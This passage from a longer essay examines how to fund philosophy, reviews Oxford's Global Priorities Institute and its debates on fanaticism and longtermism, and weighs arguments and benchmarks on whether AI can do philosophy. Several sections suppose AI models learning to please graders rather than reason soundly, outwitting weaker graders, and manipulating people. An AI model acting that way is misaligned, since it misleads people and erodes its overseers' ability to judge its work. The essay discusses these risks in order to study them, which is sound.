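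Long fellowships give philosophers time to work on questions that take more than a year or two to answer. Parfit spent most of his career in research posts at All Souls College, Oxford, with very little required teaching. But he finished *Reasons and Persons* only when the college made clear that his promotion depended on a book, so a deadline may have helped him as much as freedom did. Fellowships could free more time for people in less secure jobs. In autumn 2023, full-time American philosophers off the tenure track taught an average of 101 undergraduates, compared with 55 for those with tenure or on the tenure track.

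Donors can also choose which questions to fund, as they did with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. This is the most direct way to get neglected questions studied, and it brings together people who share enough assumptions to use one another's results. But those assumptions could also lead them all to make the same mistake, especially if they know which conclusions the donor would welcome.

Changing what philosophers get rewarded for would cost much less. Daily Nous' *The “Insanely Low Acceptance Rates” of Philosophy Journals* discusses two opposing proposals. Neil Sinhababu wants about three times as much journal space, so that good papers aren't rejected repeatedly. One objection is that philosophers would then write even more, with less attention to quality. Jennifer Whiting suggests limiting the number of pages that can be considered in a tenure decision, perhaps to 100.

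Chu and Evans likewise favour rewarding fewer, deeper papers. If Ross is right about the bottleneck, Whiting's limit looks better, since philosophers who wrote less could spend more time reading one another. The case for a limit also gets stronger as journals receive AI-written papers, though Daily Nous notes that nobody is sure how many they receive.

More money or more researchers alone would not give philosophers a reason to trust results they haven't checked, but funders could pay for reviews that would. Schliesser (2024), in *Synthetic Philosophy*, argues that intellectual specialisation creates opportunities for philosophers as well as problems, and one opportunity is to bring specialists' results together. A funder could, for example, pay two philosophers from rival communities to review a large literature and list the results that both accept. The joint statement by philosophers and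 economists on the repugnant conclusion was a small step of this kind. If a few such reviews appeared, researchers could check ten years later whether people in other communities were building on the listed results more often than on similar ones that nobody had reviewed.

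## Global priorities research as a funded experiment

Between 2018 and 2025, donors paid for an institute at Oxford to study questions they thought important and neglected. Many of the questions came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The institute and its main known funder published enough about grants and papers for outsiders to see roughly what the money bought.

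### Aims, money and staff

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) set out to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good from an impartial perspective. It also wanted academics elsewhere to work on these questions. If an extra researcher contributes most where few people are working, funding this work was sensible.

University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* names the founding donors as Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in San Francisco. The two private donors committed £2 million, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy lists six grants of its own:

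| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, increased in August 2019 | $3,112,969 | General support over five years |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs |

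These come to about $17.6 million. The periods overlap, so the table doesn't give GPI's budget for any one year. The 2018 grant was to pay for three early-career researchers, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*. By the beginning of 2022, GPI had 15 full-time researchers.

GPI's agenda widened as it grew. Under its first director, Hilary Greaves, it concentrated on longtermism. In 2023 her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, planned to do more empirical work and move into psychology, and was considering what GPI could contribute on AI (Vivalt, *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*).

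### Counting the papers

The next table sorts GPI's published list and counts each paper only once, even if it appears under two disciplines. It leaves out five books and the headings for animal welfare and effective giving.

| Discipline | Journal articles | Chapters and reference entries | Working papers and technical reports | Other, or no venue given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 55 | 10 | 31 | 5 |
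| Economics | 23 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Psychology | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 82 | 12 | 50 | 17 |

A few of the 82 journal articles were still forthcoming. Only 57 have an author whom GPI marks as staff, and the rest are by affiliates or outside contributors. The grants contributed little to some of the 57, such as a paper that Vivalt published in 2020, three years before she became director. Dividing Open Philanthropy's total by 57 gives about $309,000 an article. This figure is very crude because it excludes other donors' money, and because the funding also paid for 20 workshops, a summer programme for young researchers and training for economists.

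Many of the philosophy papers appeared in leading journals, including *Ethics* and *Noûs*. Their acceptance by referees is some evidence of quality, but not of whether their conclusions are true. In its report on 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute admitted that it had no agreed quantitative measures of its progress and relied on "crude indicators" such as the number of papers. It started a project to design better measures, but suspended it when its research manager resigned. One has to follow particular questions through the papers to find out whether the money produced answers.

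### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or fund a project that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected number of lives saved (the number of lives multiplied by the probability) is 1 for the safe option and 1,000 for the gamble. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If the odds get worse, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for it. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

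Most people find this absurd. Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. On one alternative, extra value matters less and less as the total value in the world rises. The right choice of charity can then depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, which affects the total but which no donor can change. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism have to violate a principle called reflection, which holds that if you know you would prefer an option whatever you were about to learn, you should prefer it now.

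Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a similar difficulty through a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, whose chance of working is only 0.1% lower. He then offers the same trade again and again.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
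| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade seems worth making, but anyone who makes them all is almost certain to die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must be "reckless" (accepting the final ticket), "timid" (rejecting some trade however much larger the prize becomes) or non-transitive (ranking each ticket above the one before it, but not the last above the first).

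Timidity has implausible consequences, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a person values n years of happy life at n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She accepts the first three trades, which give her a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. She refuses the fourth, and would do so even if it offered a trillion times as many years, because no number of extra years can raise the value of her prize by more than 0.1%.

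Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" that fanatics violate reflection too. The conflict comes from lotteries with no largest prize. Suppose two charities each toss their own coin until it lands heads, saving 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each charity's expected number of lives saved is infinite. If a donor who maximises expected value learns that the second charity saved eight people, or any other number, she will prefer the first charity's untossed coin. By reflection, she should then prefer the first charity before learning anything, but by the same reasoning she should also prefer the second. Russell found that weaker versions of such principles can still be used to argue for fanaticism, and that every remaining consistent position is very strange. Wilkinson defended the argument about Egypt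 in a 2024 reply.

Christian Tarsney sought a middle position. In "Against Anti-Fanaticism", he argues that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with some very plausible principles, and suggests that people may sometimes be permitted either to take the gamble or to refuse it. In a later paper he uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. He shows that when people are very unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, this modest principle requires them to maximise expected value in most ordinary choices, but not when an option's advantage depends on a minute chance of something enormous. Jacob Barrett, another GPI researcher, rejected fanaticism outright in a working paper, arguing that fanatics face many of the same problems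 as everyone else.

Philosophers therefore don't seem to have converged on a view of fanaticism, though nobody has surveyed those who work on it. They do understand the options much better now. Nobody in the exchange seems to dispute Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, and a donor who wants to ignore minute probabilities can now find out what else she would have to accept. Tarsney's result goes further and suggests a reason to treat ordinary risks differently from minute ones, though it doesn't settle what a donor should do about the minute ones.

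### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and William MacAskill, who was also at GPI, defend strong longtermism, a bolder claim than longtermism. On this view, in today's most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefits will come then. In the 2021 version of their paper, they put the expected number of future people at 10²⁴ or more. They suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then save a trillion lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 lives if spent on malaria nets. With a far more cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 would still save 100 lives in expectation.

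David Thorstad joined GPI in autumn 2020 and became one of the most persistent critics of this reasoning. Many longtermists believe that humanity is in great danger of extinction, and in "High Risk, Low Reward" he argues that this makes reducing the danger less valuable. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to get through (1 − r)/r centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the figure to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century whatever the value of r. With a 20% risk the expected number goes from 4 to 5, and with a 1% risk from 99 to 100. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one, but in Thorstad's models a high risk still limits it.

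A longtermist can escape this result by claiming that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in each century after that. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 200,000 centuries. Thorstad thinks people have given too little reason to expect such a steep fall. His opponents can reply that they don't need to be confident of it, since even a 1% chance would make the expected gain about 2,000 centuries. As that chance gets smaller, the case for strong longtermism relies more on the reasoning that makes fanaticism look absurd. In "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", Tarsney similarly found that, on some plausible assumptions, longtermist projects do better mainly because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

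Thorstad also questions how many decisions longtermism covers. In the abstract of "The scope of longtermism", included in the Global Priorities Institute's report, he argues that options rarely benefit the far future enough to outweigh everything else, and that people are often unaware of the ones that do. Longtermism could still be true for a philanthropist who can choose any cause.

The debate did not end in agreement. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited, still contains Greaves and MacAskill's case. But the debate showed that much of the disagreement is about a factual question, how risky the coming centuries will be. That is useful to know, even though philosophers have no special skill in forecasting this risk.

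### Signing a joint statement

GPI staff and affiliates also contributed to "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" (*Utilitas*, 2021), an attempt to record agreement. Its 29 authors agreed that a theory of population ethics can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate, but they did not agree on whether the conclusion is true or which theory is best.

If other philosophers accepted the statement, they could stop rejecting theories for this one reason, and a government comparing policies that affect population size would have more theories to consider. But people who disagreed with the statement had no reason to sign it, so the 29 signatures, at least six of them from GPI staff or affiliates, don't show how widely philosophers accept it. The organisers could have learned more by sending the same text to everyone who had published on population ethics and reporting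 how many refused to sign.

### Two closures and a successor

Before GPI, Oxford already had a similar institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had directed since 2005. It studied dangers to humanity and humanity's long-term prospects, and it closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the closure had been a difficult decision. According to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, the faculty has not made its reasons public.

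The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. It gives no reason for the closure, and says that interested researchers will continue many lines of its work.

Some of them have moved to the London School of Economics (LSE). In October 2026, LSE announced a Global Priorities Research Group with $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures (Weinberg 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*). Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both formerly at GPI, lead the group. It will concentrate on problems that very powerful AI could cause, and also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. LSE is advertising two research posts, each funded for four years (*Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*). Greaves and Tarsney are among the speakers at the group's first workshop, on 16 and 17 December (PhilEvents, *1st London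 Workshop on Global Priorities Research*).

### What the experiment lacked

Nobody knows what GPI's researchers would have written without it. Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism was already a GPI working paper in January 2021, seven months before he joined the staff, and Russell never worked there. GPI may have encouraged both papers through its workshops and working paper series, or both might have appeared anyway. A fair test would compare what GPI's researchers published with what the candidates it nearly hired published.

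No one independent seems to have evaluated the work. A committee at Open Philanthropy set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments, but Open Philanthropy already supported the organisation that submitted the proposal. Beckstead, who wrote the paradox paper with Thomas, was also Open Philanthropy's investigator for the 2021 grant. This overlap is no reason to doubt a proof that anyone can check, but it shows how small the field was and how hard it would have been to find a qualified judge with no connection to it.

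The researchers' prior commitments are a more serious problem for treating their conclusions as evidence. GPI said in its 2020–21 report that effective altruists played an important part in its hiring. It also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy gave $776,271 towards that office. People who already believe that they should do the most good impartially are more likely to find longtermism plausible than, say, people who put justice towards living people first. Agreement among ten researchers who shared that belief would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who had started from different views.

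Recent critics of effective altruism go further. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the movement a dangerous cult and expects it to gain billions of dollars from the AI company Anthropic's stock-market listing. Neither is writing about GPI, and a movement's faults don't refute a philosopher's argument. But their criticisms raise the fair question of whether researchers who depend on one group of donors will look hard for reasons those donors are mistaken.

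GPI's record on this is better than its critics might expect. It employed Thorstad while he attacked the case for its main research focus, published his papers in its own series and kept him as an affiliate after he moved to Vanderbilt University. It also circulated papers by outsiders who reject the idea that many small benefits can outweigh a few people's serious losses, an idea on which much of the case for longtermism relies. But its list can't show which questions nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to interest a donor. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* includes Oxford's October 2023 grants among the foundation's own, so the London group is starting with some of the same money and people.

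The new group could still be a better experiment than the old one. Before its researchers begin, it could ask them and philosophers with no ties to effective altruism how likely they think fanaticism and strong longtermism are to be true, then ask everyone again when the four-year posts end. If the outsiders moved towards the group's conclusions after reading its papers, that would be much better evidence of progress than another list of publications.

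## Arguments about whether AI could speed up philosophy

Some of the AI problems on the London group's agenda depend on questions that philosophers have never settled. If computer minds can be conscious, deleting one might be like killing someone. A company that could copy such a mind a million times would need to know whether a larger population of happy minds is better than a smaller one. Developers and governments may have to act long before philosophers agree on the answers.

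### How much time there might be

Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive range from a few years to several decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about a more demanding standard, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, though they had not seen today's systems.

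Even twenty years is a short time in philosophy. Arrhenius's general theorem came sixteen years after Parfit's book on population ethics, and philosophers still disagree about what to conclude from it. AI could also worsen the shortage of time. Suppose it made technological research ten times faster but philosophy only twice as fast. After ten years, people would have a century's worth of new technology but only twenty years' worth of new philosophy to help them use it.

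### The case for speed

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophers rarely need physical experiments. Someone working on Newcomb's problem doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, as a medical researcher would even with a million AI assistants.

An AI company could also run many copies of a capable system. In the economists' equation for research, if the exponent on the number of researchers is one half, 10,000 times as many researchers would work 100 times as fast, and a question that would have taken thirty years would take less than four months. Copies of one model would probably duplicate one another's work more than different people do, which would lower the exponent. With an exponent of a quarter, the question would take three years. Both figures are for copies that are each as good as a human philosopher.

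Strohmaier's *AI for Philosophy* (2026) argues that working at this scale would help because philosophical questions depend so much on one another. Answering a question in metaphysics may require results from semantics, epistemology or physics, and no human can follow all of these literatures. AI agents could search them for relevant claims, translate published theories into formal logic and look for counterexamples. Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, expects philosophy to become "capital-intensive", so that those who spend more on computing get better results. He considers decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas. He knows of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, but existing systems have disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and found a new algorithm for multiplying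 matrices.

AI could partly fix the problem Ross describes, that philosophers divide up their work and never combine the results. An AI system could read everything written on well-being and work out what it implies for theories of right action. But philosophers who won't take a colleague's result on trust have little reason to trust an AI system's synthesis of a thousand such results unless they can check it.

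In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros think AI tools could do as much for philosophy as writing did. The tools they describe range from ones that recommend papers to ones that take in thousands of propositions and work out which combinations are consistent. The latter kind could quickly reveal that an argument uses one word in two senses. But it would not show which consistent combination is true, and on most big questions several rival views are internally consistent.

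Bentham's Bulldog argues more ambitiously that AI could find true answers to philosophical questions. Humans didn't evolve to solve Newcomb's problem, but they did evolve a general ability to reason, and he thinks they have used it to gain some philosophical knowledge, such as that logical positivism is false. AI developers can aim for philosophical ability directly, so they should be able to do better than natural selection did. He gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He concedes that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, in which case a system that began with mistaken intuitions would end up with consistent but mistaken beliefs.

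*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* draws a similar conclusion from the views of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford. He holds that philosophy is a science in which thousands of researchers make small contributions, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If so, machines that can automate mathematics and physics should also be able to automate philosophy. The essay expresses doubt about this, though, because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works.

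A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether philosophy can do without observation. Bentham's Bulldog had cited the belief that stars still exist after they pass beyond the edge of the observable universe, which nobody can check. The reader replied that people are confident of this because of physics, which rests on many observations, and that ethics is no different. Anderson's account of abolition partly supports this reply. If people corrected their moral reasoning partly because slaves escaped and revolted, then some moral learning cannot happen faster than the events that prompt it. AI could still help people draw conclusions from what has already happened.

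### Training without an answer key

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for years that AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at most other intellectual work. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) starts with the image generators of the time, which drew beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers. Hands were difficult because the training images showed them small, partly hidden and in many different positions. But anyone can recognize a badly drawn hand, and developers can take more photographs if they need more examples. He later noted that AI-generated hands had become much better.

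Good philosophy, like images of hands, is scarce in AI training data, but Dai thinks none of the remedies for badly generated hands will work for philosophy. Nobody can produce much more good philosophy quickly, nobody has a good explicit account of how philosophy works, and people can't easily tell whether a system is getting better at it.

This matters because of how developers train models to reason. They have a model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts, and reinforce whatever led to high scores. A program can check a mathematical proof, but the score for a philosophical argument has to come from someone's opinion, so a model may learn to write arguments that graders like rather than sound ones. The persuasion experiments suggest this is a real danger, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

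Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, explains why success would be hard to recognise by comparing philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer at any time and never signals that it has finished. Even if the computer had settled on the right answer and would never change it again, somebody watching the screen could not know that. Philosophers may be in the same position, because a new argument could always overturn the current view, whereas a proof normally ends a mathematical debate.

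Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked results and its abilities on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Philosophy is also open-ended, but rejected computer science papers are only indirect evidence of how well AI can do philosophy.

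One commenter told Dai that people would notice if an AI system was bad at philosophy and would not hand power to it, just as they wouldn't employ it as a mathematician if it was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that people might not recognise bad but persuasive arguments. He also thinks the mistakes could be permanent, because people with sufficiently advanced technology might lock in their present values, whereas a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy.

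Dai's argument is less convincing for some kinds of philosophy than for others. Epistemologists needed no agreed procedure to see that Gettier's counterexamples worked. If AI systems produced more counterexamples as clear as Gettier's, philosophers could probably recognise them. They would have much more trouble judging an argument for a positive theory of free will.

### Letting each generation grade the next

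It is easier to recognise that Parfit is doing excellent philosophy than to write like him. Bentham's Bulldog builds a plan on this difference, similar to what AI researchers call scalable oversight:

1. Philosophers grade AI models on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for unwelcome conclusions.
2. Developers train the models towards higher grades until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
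3. These models grade the next generation, which then grades the one after it.

Even the first step, having people grade philosophical arguments, is difficult. *AI Impacts' Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes how four judges assessed 90 entries on closely related questions. One judge nominated a set of essays for the $7,000 top prize, which it won. Another judge, the philosopher David Manley, advised people who read those essays to read an opposing entry as a counterbalance. The judges could agree on winners without agreeing on which arguments were right. Human graders also make errors of their own. For example, the order in which philosophers see moral dilemmas influences their verdicts.

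The later steps could go wrong even if the first succeeded. If each generation of graders has a 95% chance of passing on a sound standard, the chance that the standard is still sound after ten generations is about 60%. A model much cleverer than its graders might also find arguments that earn high marks for the wrong reasons. Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to, according to Forethought's summary of the interview.

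Skilled philosophers may also fail to agree. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case neither would get better grades. He suggests training several lines of models and trusting them where they agree. But models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be better evidence if the lines were deliberately started with different views.

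### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, would use questions with known answers to choose how an AI should reason about philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. Developers would then test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put philosophical questions to whichever did best.

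This avoids the need for anyone to grade philosophy. But the tests can only distinguish between constitutions that lead to different answers on the test questions. Suppose two systems reason identically about everything except ethics, where one relies on the judgment that the surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs and the other relies on the principle that the surgeon should produce the most happiness. They would do equally well at predicting elections and proving theorems, so their scores would give no reason to prefer either one's ethics.

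Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason about checkable questions may not be right for uncheckable ones, and that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. In reply to a reader of the Forethought newsletter, he suggested also testing the systems on uncheckable questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader also wanted to ask whether the systems' rules are plausible in themselves. Both additions seem sensible, but they bring back the human judgments the plan was supposed to avoid.

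The plan also needs several superintelligent systems to begin, so it can't help with decisions about whether to build the first one. Researchers could start a weaker version now by varying how existing models weigh evidence, seeing which variants forecast best, and checking whether those variants agree on philosophical questions more than the others do.

### Keeping to proofs

A more modest plan would use AI only for philosophical results that take the form of a proof, such as Arrhenius's theorems. In another example, the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society as a whole rank risky options consistently, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must judge outcomes by a weighted sum of individuals' welfare.

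An AI system could search thousands of sets of plausible axioms for surprising consequences. A proof assistant would check each proof, a second system would throw out results that follow trivially from known ones, and philosophers would read the rest. Nobody would have to trust the AI's judgment about ethics, and developers wouldn't have to train it on graders' opinions, training that might make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

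The mathematics in Harsanyi's and Arrhenius's results is not especially advanced, so the difficult part is finding axioms worth studying. A program can confirm that five axioms conflict, but not that anyone should care about them or that their symbols capture what people mean by "better" or "fair". A system could easily produce theorems that hold only because of one oddly chosen definition.

Even if AI proved impossibility theorems faster, people would still have to decide which axiom to give up. But the theorems could be very useful in particular cases. If a developer plans to give an AI system five rules for weighing different people's interests, it would help to have a proof that no system can follow all five before the system is deployed.

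### What Carlsmith thinks alignment requires

Alignment is the task of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that alignment needs some philosophy, but less than many people suppose. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself.

Carlsmith starts from the idea that people use philosophy to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, most people know what honesty requires between friends, but not what it requires of a machine that can predict how a listener will react to every possible phrasing. He calls philosophy "human-like" when it extends concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some questions may have no objectively right answer. Even on those questions, people may still care that AI extends their concepts in their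 way rather than an alien way.

Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects advanced AI to acquire the ability eventually, since a superintelligence would know how people reason. Making sure it reasons that way is harder, especially because no experiment can show that an ethical conclusion is right.

He doesn't think developers need to solve consciousness, decision theory or metaethics first, or even know which procedure would solve them. They would need far more philosophy if they planned to give control of the whole future to a machine that nobody could correct, but he thinks they should build systems that follow instructions and leave people in charge. Such a system doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. It can often ask when it is unsure, and many philosophical mistakes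 do limited damage.

Manipulation is his main exception. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems routinely manipulated people, yet philosophers have no good account of what separates persuasion from manipulation. Asking people may not help, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or leave no time for a reply, and the system's explanation could itself determine their answer. Developers can't put this problem off until better AI is available, because they will be relying on advice from systems that can already manipulate them.

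Wei Dai replied that people disagree so much about philosophy that much of it must be wrong, so copying human philosophy would copy its errors. Developers would also have to choose whose philosophy to copy. They could impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and he finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different philosophies on reflection, and treats this as part of the wider question of whose wishes an AI system should serve.

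Their main disagreement is over what happens if philosophy lags behind. Carlsmith thinks people can take the next few steps well without knowing all the later ones. Dai fears it will be too late to stop by the time anyone discovers that AI is worse at philosophy than at everything else. Carlsmith's approach therefore depends on people keeping the power to correct mistakes and noticing them in time.

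### Whether people should do the thinking themselves

Some philosophers don't want machines to speed up philosophy. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman objects to colleagues who say that nobody would care how researchers found a cure for cancer as long as it worked. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters who had an idea and how they expressed it. He also thinks that discussion with other people is part of philosophy, and that AI can't understand beauty or obligation because it has no feelings. He doesn't expect AI or anyone else to produce a "pile of truths", because the same theories keep coming back after they have supposedly been refuted.

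One reply to Kaufman was that he had overlooked the questions that stopped counting as philosophy once people could answer them, such as whether matter consists of atoms. Another was that philosophers can learn which arguments fail and why, even if they never establish a theory, and that AI should be very good at working through the many combinations of claims and objections. A commenter who sided with Kaufman argued that even if philosophers are looking for truths, working something out for oneself may be valuable enough to outweigh the time AI would save.

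This is a good reason for a philosopher to go on writing her own papers. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to protect computer minds, because the government mainly needs the right answer. But governments also need citizens to accept their laws, and people who have thought through the reasons for a law might be less likely to stop supporting it when it becomes expensive.

### Waiting instead

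If philosophy can't go faster, people could delay the decisions that depend on it. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. Ord thinks people would need to be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step, but wouldn't have to answer every question first. Dai has suggested something similar on a smaller scale, with leading philosophers and AI researchers working in a safe environment without time pressure.

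Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary changes in technology and custom build up within decades into changes that nobody could reverse with reasonable effort. He argued that preventing this for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. This is a serious objection to pausing change across the whole world, but a weaker one to delaying a few decisions, such as settling other galaxies or giving an AI system powers that nobody can take back.

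Even if advanced AI were delayed, the extra time might not bring answers. If van Inwagen is right about human ability, or if Helton is right that philosophical methods are still primitive, people could spend centuries repeating the same arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about moral convergence apply here too. During the delay, people would also go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and a country that waited would have to trust its rivals to wait too.

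Some delay may come without anyone planning it. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. If they are right, philosophers could have years between the arrival of a capability and its widespread use. But a company can make some decisions, such as how to train its next model, without waiting for anyone else.

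Dai sees one narrow way in which AI could itself lead people to wait. A system that was poor at philosophy might realise this, understand why it was dangerous and advise people to stop building more powerful systems. He thinks AI will probably lack this strategic understanding by default, but that it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

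## Tests of AI systems on philosophical work

Dai's fear that people won't notice if AI is bad at philosophy is partly about testing. Several research groups have tried to measure how well AI systems do philosophical work. They have no agreed answers to mark against, so they use experts' ratings of arguments, philosophers' recorded opinions, and blind comparisons with answers written by people.

### Rating critiques of an argument

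People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection to it is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 442 short position statements on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of them, about half written by AI models. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several features, including whether its claims were correct and how central a point it attacked, and then gave it an overall score.

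One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

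The researchers graded each model as a judge by checking whether it ranked pairs of critiques in the same order as Emery Cooper, the main rater. A model that reversed a pair received a penalty equal to the gap between her two scores, so the penalty was larger for ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one than for reversing two mediocre ones.

| Judge | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
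| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

The differences between the top three are within the margin of error. Random guessing should get about half the comparisons wrong, so a judge that got every one wrong would receive the maximum penalty of about 0.35. GPT-5's penalty was still nearly a quarter of that.

Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Extended reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 (lower is better) and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to philosophy. If they are right, this result supports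 Dai's view.

A low penalty shows that a model agrees with Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques. In the Aunt Dahlia case, agreeing with Cooper is much the same as being right, but on a harder question it may only mean sharing her taste. She rechecked the ratings where she and the best AI judges disagreed most, which probably caught some mistakes but may have moved her ratings towards theirs. The researchers warn that a model could do well without understanding the arguments. The model-written critiques tended to be weak and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong, so a judge could improve its score a lot by recognising who wrote each critique.

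### Simulating 277 philosophers

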